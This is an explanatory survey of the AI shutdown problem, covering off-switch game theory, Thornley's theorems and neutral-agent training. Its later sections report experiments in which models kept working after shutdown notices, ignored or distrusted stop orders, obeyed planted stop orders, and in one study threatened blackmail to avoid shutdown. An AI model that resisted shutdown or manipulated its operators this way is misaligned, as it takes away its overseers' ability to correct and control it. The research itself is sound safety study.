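Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an argument about this between Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*. Its author, Scott Alexander, illustrated the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Learning that the colour is red doesn't make the AI any more willing to stop making paperclips.

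Russell replied that staying on to gather information is itself an action, so the machine can propose it and wait for an answer. It would ask first unless it was certain what people would say. He saw no problem with the machine staying on if that was guaranteed to be harmless. He said the paperclip example also assumed that the machine assigned zero probability to what people actually want, which its designers should never allow. He added that a machine with a slightly wrong idea of human wishes might still give people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, which would probably be far more than they could achieve alone.

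Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop deferring before it is certain, as soon as it expects that no further evidence would be worth collecting. It can also predict when this will happen and protect itself in advance. He thought that any method of learning human values that people now know how to write down would settle on values disastrously different from human ones. A method that did work would produce a machine that nobody needed to switch off, but the machine still wouldn't let people change how it learned values.

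Russell is right about the game as he and his colleagues defined it. A person who judged perfectly would leave the machine on if that were better for her, so if she wants it off, a machine with sound beliefs should conclude that staying on is worth less than shutting down, and that its estimate of 100 was wrong. But real people make mistakes, and a much more capable machine could have good reason to think they were making one. Refusing to shut down would help them if the machine understood their wishes correctly, but if it didn't, the same reasoning would lead it to refuse when they most needed the switch. Alexander thought the dispute depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong idea of human wishes that nothing could correct.

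### One wrong sign

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goal by interacting with her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error could remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. Depending on the person's preferences, the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or to be a disaster worth −50. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so that the machine assigns +54 to the disaster. A machine with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the person tells it. The error therefore causes the disaster 5 percent of the time, which reduces the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average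 is negative, and people would be better off without the machine.

Giving the person a way to order a shutdown doesn't help. The faulty machine understands the order but has no reason to obey, because it is sure the result will be good whichever preferences she has. If engineers instead wire in a shutdown command that the machine can't refuse, she can ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. She gets 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

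This protection also fails if the machine can avoid situations where the command works. Compensating it for shutdown prevents this only if avoiding those situations would leave it worse off. If it can gain even a little by avoiding them, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else, it will.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the machine's goals and probabilities contain no such errors. Carey argues that people want an off switch precisely for when something has gone wrong with the rest of the system. The test that Milli and colleagues proposed could also miss some errors. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it records them as the same. It watches a person repeatedly choose the good action, finds that it predicted her behaviour perfectly, and then does the bad one.

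Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module with code simple enough for engineers to verify. The module should work even if the rest of the program contains serious mistakes, and the machine should have a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought this was feasible but did not supply a design. The proposal is closer than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' machine to what sceptics usually mean by an off switch, because it doesn't depend on the machine agreeing that it should stop.

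### What the person doesn't know

Even a machine with the right goal may bypass a person who reasons perfectly. In the original game, the person knows everything she needs to judge the machine's action. Garber and colleagues studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

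| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Legacy code can't do much damage, and when the assistant asks, she knows the code is modern.

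Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if she knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less, the opposite of what designers would expect. Another version of the example has three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When she can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask, but when she can see the whole number, it should run one kind of code without asking. The average result then improves from 1 to about 1.33. In some cases, letting the assistant send her one additional message can turn it from one that always asks into one that hardly ever does.

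These examples don't show that the assistant would fight for its survival. In the game, running code without permission and disabling an off switch are the same move, but in practice an assistant could do the first without the second. Its choice also benefits the person by the measure she and the assistant share. Garber and colleagues warn that this measure may leave out some of what she wants, and they don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples.

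The findings are more worrying when a machine knows far more than its operators and can't explain it all to them. In theory, the operators could keep control without losing anything if the machine told them everything it knew, but they would have to understand it and decide before the delay did too much harm.

### Hearing an answer and obeying it

Neth found another gap between learning from people and deferring to them, using an example adapted from Russell. An assistant called Rob is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90.

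- Book without asking: 40
- Ask, and do what she says: 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5

Rob asks, though the advantage is small. Now suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability e. Rob may mishear it, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 once e is more than about 1.2 percent. Rob tolerates so few mistakes because there is little to lose by booking. On average, Alice loses 5 if she dislikes the hotel and gains 45 if she likes it.

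At an error rate of 2 percent, Rob would be happy to hear her answer but would book the hotel even after a "no". There would still be about a 16 percent chance that she would like it, so booking would be worth about 2.8 on average. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which implies only that free information doesn't hurt, not that a decision maker should give up the right to act against advice.

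Putting Alice in the wrong hotel would matter little, but Neth also gives a more serious example, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine would go ahead without asking if it was confident enough that people would approve and suspected that their answers might mislead it. Whether it was right would depend on its initial beliefs about their wishes. Designers hoped that making the machine uncertain would save them from having to specify those wishes correctly, but specifying the beliefs correctly may be just as hard.

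Neth also questions whether advanced machines would value information as Good assumed. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to bad outcomes or allow vague probabilities, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to learn something that might mislead them. In an extreme case, a machine that judges each option only by its worst result would switch itself off, which is worth 0, rather than ask somebody who might mistakenly approve an action worth −10. That machine is harmless but useless, and the theorem no longer describes its behavior.

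Even a machine that maximises expected utility might not be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, and hardware can fail. Neth argues that any such doubt creates some situation in which the machine would do better to refuse free information. This rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but it doesn't show that refusals would be common. Misleading answers are a more pressing problem, because people often misstate what they want.

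A machine that needs permission may also try to influence the answer. For example, Rob could mention the hotel's pool and leave out the building site next door. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, found that an agent that learns its goal while acting on it may steer its learning towards an easier goal, or refuse to learn at all. They looked for learning methods that prevent this by treating the goal as a fact about the world for the agent to discover.

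### Where this leaves the two sides

The off-switch game supports the self-preservation reply, since a machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable a switch that somebody might press by mistake. The machine in the game has an off switch from the start, so Uther's expectation that one would be easy to build in doesn't answer this reply.

Sceptics can reply that resistance comes from how designers specify the goal and is not an inevitable result of intelligence. If the machine's goal is to do what people want, and it is uncertain what that is and treats their judgement as more reliable than its own, it has an incentive to keep the switch working, however intelligent it is. This is a stronger defence of the non-resistance premise than Harris or Uther offered. But it applies only to a machine that already has roughly the right goal, and people rely on the plug as protection against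 machines that don't.

It is also unclear how to build such a machine with current methods. Alexander pointed out that developers mostly create AI by rewarding a neural network for good results, and this process has no obvious place for uncertainty about human wishes. Russell replied that future systems might combine neural networks with parts that people program directly. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that games of this kind are mainly a tool for analysis. He thought building them into the AI of the time would "not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own", because the available methods couldn't track the kinds of uncertainty that an advanced system would need.

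## Later theorems and designs for agents that accept shutdown

The off-switch game and the 2015 shutdown problem are both mainly about agents that maximise expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) showed that much of the difficulty remains for a wider class of agents. Thornley keeps the 2015 conditions except the one about successors, so the agent must still neither prevent nor cause a press of the shutdown button. He is concerned with agents that know people can switch them off and are able to interfere with this, unlike DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero.

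### Prevent, leave or press

In Thornley's setting, the agent can try to prevent the press, leave the button alone, or try to bring the press about. Suppose the chance of a press is 10 percent if it tries to prevent one, 50 percent if it leaves the button alone and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. None of these options costs it anything. If an expected utility maximiser values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 5, it compares them like this:

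- Prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5
- Leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5
- Press: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

The agent tries to prevent the press. If it valued shutting down at 15, the figures would be 10.5, 12.5 and 14.5, and it would try to get the button pressed.

Thornley's first theorem extends this to any agent that meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
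2. It predicts what it will do at the next step and takes this into account now.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, only about what happens as a result.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care which of them is more likely.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers a better chance of getting whatever it prefers.

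Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers to shut down. Designers who want the agent to leave the button alone therefore have to break one of the conditions or give the agent no preference about the button.

Some of the conditions are poor ones to break. An agent that broke the second wouldn't think even one step ahead, and one that broke the sixth could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Thornley doubts that breaking the fourth or fifth would keep an agent away from the button. Armstrong's utility indifference breaks the first, because its compensation varies with the situation, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found in 2015.

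### Why it is hard not to care

Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have a preference about the button. It adds the assumption of completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one prospect, however small, makes the agent prefer it.

Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one. It must then prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. For each short run, the agent can therefore be indifferent to at most one long run, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings. In the other 30 or more,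 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

Interfering with the button usually takes time or energy that the agent could have spent on its task, but the third theorem shows that a patient agent may interfere anyway. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between finding nothing tomorrow and being off. It would then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, if that let it find the 101. Designers could make the agent less patient, but it would then be less willing to do work whose benefits come later.

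Training the agent to dislike interfering with its button could break the third condition. In the three-option example, preventing the press gains the agent only 2 compared with leaving the button alone, so a dislike worth more than 2 would be enough. Thornley thinks this can be at most part of the solution, because an agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. The dislike might also be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent later gets a chance to achieve far more.

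### An agent that is neutral about how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness instead. Human preferences often have gaps. Someone torn between becoming a nurse and a musician will probably still be torn if the nursing job pays £100 more a year, so they can't have been exactly indifferent. Thornley wants an agent to have a similar gap between any two runs of different lengths. It would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts it found in each.

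Thornley uses "preference" to mean reliable choice, so an agent with no preference between two options sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. He argues that this would not make the agent resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent never treats any length of run as impossible. Even if it lets people press the button, they might not press it. Each option gives it some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one, and resisting only changes how likely each is.

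Thornley then argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. For example, a customer who has no preference among five ice cream flavours, and gets one by spinning a wheel, won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley proves that, under these conditions, the agent never gives anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely. He calls this property neutrality.

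In the three-option example, suppose any attempt to influence the button costs the agent 1, however long it runs.

| | Value if it shuts down early | Value if it stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 |
| Prevent the press | 4 | 9 |
| Cause the press | 4 | 9 |

An expected utility maximiser would still prevent the press, because preventing it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, compared with 7.5 for leaving the button alone. A neutral agent compares only figures in the same column, so it leaves the button alone, which is better in both columns.

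The guarantee depends on resistance having some downside for the agent. Without one, the options would tie in both columns and the agent might choose any of them. Thornley thinks there will nearly always be a downside, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. People can add to it by training the agent to dislike resisting. Even a weak and patchy dislike helps, though it would not be enough to control an ordinary maximiser.

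### Exceptions to neutrality

Thornley discusses several cases that his main result doesn't cover. In one, an agent that cares only about paperclips might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. Since the agent isn't trying to resist shutdown, he suggests having several ways of shutting it down that it is unlikely to block by chance.

The case is harder when the agent would learn something from surviving. Suppose that if it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one. If it resists, it makes none in a short run but 10 in a long one, because successful resistance would show that it is powerful enough to make more. Neither option is better at both lengths, so neutrality doesn't rule out resistance. Thornley replies that the agent would put very little effort into resisting, because succeeding that way would be even stronger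 evidence of power. In his example, the effort makes the agent only 0.01 percentage points more likely to avoid an early shutdown. That is less reassuring if the agent is so capable that a small effort is enough to prevent shutdown.

A neutral agent might also build other agents to help with its work, and these might resist shutdown. Thornley expects the agent to copy itself instead, since copying is easy and the copies would be neutral too. To train a different kind of helper, it would have to work out how to make the helper do what it wants. But it could avoid this work by downloading or renting somebody else's model, if one was available.

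The agent also has to be useful, which sometimes means giving up a gain now for a larger one later. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow. There is a 1 percent chance that it will shut down before tomorrow. The first option is better if it does and the second is better if it doesn't, so neutrality alone doesn't settle the matter. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule in which the agent adds up the value of each option across the possible lengths and ignores how likely they are:

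- Earn $1 today: 1 + 1 = 2
- Invest for tomorrow: 0 + 3 = 3

The agent invests, as its user would want. But it would also invest if the chance of shutdown were 99 percent, when investing would earn 3 cents on average. Designers can choose how much weight each length gets, but the agent doesn't adjust those weights when a shutdown becomes more likely. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible learners had a similar fault, since they didn't prepare for interruptions they could have predicted.

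### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and four co-authors devised a reward called DReST to train this kind of agent and first tried it on simple learners in small grid worlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) used it to train neural networks and a language model. In a grid world, an agent moves between squares and collects coins for a set number of steps, and it can press a button to delay shutdown. It plays the same world repeatedly, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length of run.

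Suppose, to simplify, that the agent plays twice and earns 1 for the first run. It earns 1 for the second if it chooses a different length and 0.9 if it repeats the first. Always choosing the same length earns 1.9 in total. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate, but choosing at random earns 1.95 on average. Coins count only as a share of what the agent could have collected in a run of the same length, so the agent has no reason to prefer longer runs.

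Cullen and colleagues tested the agents in new grid worlds and measured usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collects in a run of its chosen length. The agents scored 11 or 18 percent higher than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from learning habits that worked only in the training worlds.

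*Towards shutdownable agents*, a fuller account of the project on LessWrong, describes tests of two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, both models chose short and long runs about equally often, and almost always picked the better option of the length they chose.

The models also answered 500 questions in which they could give up some of their score to make shutdown more likely to happen later. Their average probability of doing so fell from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. This is encouraging because their training had not included questions of this kind. But a neutral agent would never give up any score to delay shutdown, and the scores were hypothetical. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

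### An agent that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. If such an agent values being off at 10 and staying on at 0, preventing a press of the shutdown button is worth 1 to it, leaving the button alone is worth 5, and causing a press is worth 9. The agent can meet all six of Thornley's conditions, but it fails his separate requirement that it not try to cause a press. Its designers therefore keep the button out of its reach and press it in return for useful work.

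An agent that seeks shutdown does nothing useful if it can reach the shutdown button first. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes one such agent, from 2016, as "suicidal" because it shuts down immediately if it can.

Goldstein and Robinson think developers could build the AI they propose with reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. They also argue that it would avoid some dangerous instrumental goals and act as a trip wire for dangerous abilities. If it discovered how to break out of its restrictions, it would use that ability to reach the off switch, and its developers would find it had stopped, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would use the ability to keep playing.

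Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent whose goal is to be shut down would manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. Critics are less sure, because causing harm might be the quickest way to get people to press the button, and greater harm might get a quicker response. Defenders reply that any machine whose goal depends on what people do has some reason to manipulate them, which is true, but this machine has a particular reason to alarm them. If operators shut it down as soon as it makes a threat, it has no need to carry out the threat, but it has still achieved its goal by threatening them. It might also build a helper to stop anyone turning it back on, and the helper might not seek shutdown itself.

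### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins by proving that, in certain worlds, no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions. In these worlds, the agent gets a reward of 0 forever if it switches off, but it can rewire its reward to more than double the normal maximum. Some catastrophes that people would hate also give it positive reward. The agent can therefore get more reward by rewiring itself, or even by causing a catastrophe, than by switching off.

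Nayebi's alternative has five separate utilities, in order of importance:

1. Wait for the person's permission.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that permanently close off other options.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds these utilities up, but their weights are far enough apart that doing the task better can't make up for acting without permission. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the agent gets 100 for waiting and −100 for acting without permission. Leaving aside the three utilities in between, acting without permission could gain the agent at most 20 on the task but would lose it 200. This design breaks Thornley's third condition, because the agent cares about how it treats the switch as well as what happens afterwards.

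Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy for this agent is always to wait for permission, keep the switch working and tell the truth. This holds whatever each side knows, so giving the person more information can't make the agent defer less, although it could in Garber and colleagues' version. But in their example of an assistant deleting files, always asking lowers the average result from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi also assumes, rather than proves, that the agent will stop when told to, because the game doesn't let it ignore the person's answer after waiting for it.

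A real system would have to learn these utilities, and would make some errors. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure in one round is then at most

C × (planning error + 4 × modelling error)

where C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights widen. If C is 0.2 and both errors are 0.1, the agent fails at most 10 percent of the time. But the modelling error is the largest error in any possible course of events, and developers can't establish that by testing a sample. Nayebi says the remaining difficulty is the ordinary one of collecting enough data and getting systems to generalise from it. That is also why Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike interfering with its button would be reliable.

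Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If attackers can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever disobey, but it is feasible to check whether it disobeys within a limited number of steps. An agent that accepts correction can still do harm, so the proof that people benefit also requires Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

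### Priorities that no task can outweigh

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) combine ideas from the off-switch game and Thornley's theorems in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The signalling-game result is that a machine must be uncertain about what fallible people want. They add that it must also allow for gaps in people's preferences, whereas Thornley proposed gaps in the agent's own preferences.

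Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them might choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. The model would treat this switch as irrational, which could make it less likely to defer to that person.

Under a "non-Archimedean" utility, no number of small gains can outweigh certain losses. Ordinary utilities let enough small gains outweigh any loss. For example, a chess robot that treated defying its operator as equivalent to losing 700 games let the operator unplug it when it had 1,000 games left to play, but not when it had 100,000. If it could play for ever, no finite penalty would be enough to make it accept shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues rank obeying a shutdown instruction above every task, so no number of games can justify disobeying it. Nayebi can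 use finite weights because the value of the task has a fixed limit.

They also want the machine to prefer shutting down if the person tells it to, and staying on if she tells it not to. They show that, in their model, a machine can't be both useful and willing to shut down unless its preference depends on the instruction in this way. They admit that this simple rule is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

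If absolute priority applies even to small risks, the machine will give up any amount of useful work to become very slightly more likely to obey a future order. Soares and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2015.

### Stopping when somebody asks

Thorstad argues that an agent can prefer to keep going and still prefer to stop once someone asks it to. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it picks up on a walk, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it, and it does. He argues that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop, so it doesn't show what the agent would do after a request.

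In the three-option example, a request might be alarming enough to lower the value of staying on from 10 to 2, while shutting down is still worth 5.

- Prevent: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3
- Leave: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5
- Press: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7

The agent now wants to shut down, even though it still meets all six conditions. It might also care about respecting people's wishes for its own sake, which would break the third condition. Thorstad writes that his dog is sometimes disobedient, but "he will not eat me". He concludes that anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe has to show that agents will badly misunderstand people's wishes or hardly care about them, not just that they will fail to do everything people want.

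Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't rule out such an agent. But the agent's willingness to stop takes effect only after somebody asks, and until then it may have a reason to prevent the request, for example by hiding what it is doing. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, but in his model the request comes before the agent chooses what to do about the button. An agent that cared enough about people's wishes wouldn't hide from them, but that part of its training may fail. *Towards shutdownable agents* describes neutrality as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals.

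### What neutrality costs

Thorstad also argues that neutral agents' safety comes with worse performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a game that lasts two steps, or 2 coins if it presses a button that extends the game to five steps. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 2 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Both agents would still get perfect scores on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

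Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether they go to jail for not paying taxes or stay free, they will be better off if they haven't paid. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. He argues that the neutral agent similarly ignores that pressing the button would give it more time to collect coins.

Thornley answers this kind of objection with the example of a shady character who offers to protect your car for $10. Whether or not somebody smashes the windscreen, you would rather have kept the money. But you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely and you prefer an intact one. The neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it isn't ignoring any of its preferences.

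This shows that the agent is consistent, but its owner may still want the 100 coins. *Towards shutdownable agents* accepts that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. The researchers chose a different measure because an agent that maximised total coins would have to prefer longer runs and so might resist shutdown.

Thornley's point about uncertainty is a better answer to the owner. The agent in Thorstad's game chooses at random because it can fix the length of the game. Outside such simple games, an agent can never be sure how long it will run, and under Thornley's rule it must then do as well as it can across the possible lengths. The owner mainly loses the work that the agent could have done by giving something up to stay on longer. Some of that work would be harmless. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, for example, a neutral delivery robot has no reason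 to spend time recharging. Designers could avoid this by counting only shutdowns that people order.

In the grid worlds, neutral agents overtook ordinary agents on the same-length measure early in training, within the first 10 million of 100 million steps. The researchers have not yet tested how well neutral agents perform on a measure that also counts what they lose by not staying on longer.

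## What current AI systems do when told they will be shut down

The theorems are about ideal agents, and Cullen and colleagues specially trained their language models to be neutral about shutdown. Other researchers test the premise that the machine won't resist on models much as companies release them. They warn a model that a shutdown is coming, or order it to stop, and record what it does next.

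### Maths problems interrupted by a shutdown

Thorstad calls a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. By his account, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

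OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time when they had not been told to allow it. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over the current task, but only 2 percent of the time when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

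Thorstad finds the high initial rates of resistance unsurprising because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. It is harder to explain why Grok 4 kept resisting after being told not to.

A small replication on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, used the original code to test another OpenAI model, o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 percent of 100 runs, although its instructions asked it to allow a shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 22 percent. Someone outside the original team therefore reproduced the effect, at least on the same task.

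In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that shutdown took priority and explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. With these clearer instructions, the models stopped resisting, even when told that a newer system would replace them. In another version, the models received the shutdown order only after handing in their answers, and they always obeyed, even without the clearer instructions. The follow-up didn't include Grok 4, so it doesn't show that the same wording would have worked on that model.

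### Orders to stop during ordinary work

A model that ignores an order to stop may doubt that the order is genuine. Attackers can hide instructions in a file or web page that an agent reads, and developers train agents not to obey them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents an order to stop with a digital signature, and let them ask for confirmation that the signature belonged to the trusted operator before deciding what to do. Thornley, who proposed neutral agents, co-wrote the paper.

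To test how models respond to shutdown, they take a recording of an agent doing a task, cut it off at some point, insert an order to stop and ask a model for the next response. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents type commands to a computer; and SWE-chat, a set of developers' real conversations with coding agents. Combining these with seven models, six versions of the order and ten cutting points gave 63,000 tests.

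The models disobeyed 0.8 percent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each disobeyed no more than 0.3 percent of the time in any collection. Results for the other models depended heavily on the setting. For example, Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with publicly available weights, disobeyed 0.9 percent of the time on SWE-bench but 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench.

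The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and another in which they planted a false order in data that the agent read during its task. The Terminal-Bench results show why an agent needs to know who is giving the order.

| Model | Disobeyed when it could check the signature | Disobeyed when it had no way to check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
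| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini nearly always stopped when its operator told it to, but it usually stopped for an impostor too. Fable 5 ignored almost every planted shutdown order, but also nearly a quarter of the real orders it couldn't verify. When it could check signatures, it obeyed every real order. Much of the apparent resistance is therefore caution about who gave the order, and signatures can reduce it. But signatures only help an operator who has the key, and someone rushing to stop a misbehaving agent may not have it.

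Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the disobedient responses came after the agent had received confirmation that the order was genuine, though that is fewer than 200 cases in 21,000 tests. On the other two collections, most disobedient agents issued the next command for their task without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

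Two other AI models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. After the order to stop, their estimates averaged about 95 percent for SWE-bench, 98 percent for Terminal-Bench and 79 percent for SWE-chat. They gave transcripts of real use 81 percent, so they could hardly tell the SWE-chat tests from real work. This makes the good results on SWE-chat, where four of the seven models never disobeyed, more reassuring than good results on an obvious test, though the tested models may still have noticed something the judges missed.

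Biyani and colleagues tested whether agents obey an order once it arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. The researchers also blocked any commands the models tried to issue, so the tests don't show whether a disobedient agent could have kept running. Summer Yue's agent also ignored her instructions, but she was still able to shut it down.

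### A simulated threat of replacement

Thorstad describes a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4, then Anthropic's leading model family, read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other companies also behaved badly in similar scenarios.

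This is closer to what Good and Hinton had in mind than an agent that goes on fixing bugs, because the model tried to change the mind of the person in charge of the switch before the shutdown began. But Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario in which the model faced a threat and had a means of blackmail, so the result shows that the model could do this but doesn't measure how often it would in a real office.

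### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why models resist. The explanations make different predictions, although they overlap.

| Explanation | When a model should resist | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning: the model works out that it can't achieve its goal while off | Whenever shutdown would frustrate its goal, including before anyone orders one | A goal that favours stopping when asked |
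| Task-completion habit: training has rewarded it for getting past obstacles | During an unfinished task, whether the obstacle is a shutdown or something else | Finishing or cancelling the task |
| Ambiguous instructions: it can't tell whether the task or the shutdown comes first | When its instructions conflict | Telling it which comes first |
| Imitation: it acts like the AIs it has read about | When its situation resembles a story about an AI under threat | Learning from different stories |

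None of these requires a wish to survive for its own sake. A model with such a wish should have resisted shutdown after it had finished its maths problems, or when it learned that a newer system would replace it. The models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested didn't resist in either case. Their results are still consistent with a mild preference for staying on that clear instructions can override. The self-preservation reply doesn't depend on a survival instinct either, so its defenders can concede the point without weakening their argument.

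Ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance in the maths experiment, since clearer instructions nearly always reduced it. This explanation is less convincing where the instructions were already fairly clear. One of the orders on SWE-chat told the agent to stop and not to continue with the task, and Qwen disobeyed it 18 percent of the time. Grok 4 also resisted 67 percent of the time after an explicit attempt to remove the ambiguity.

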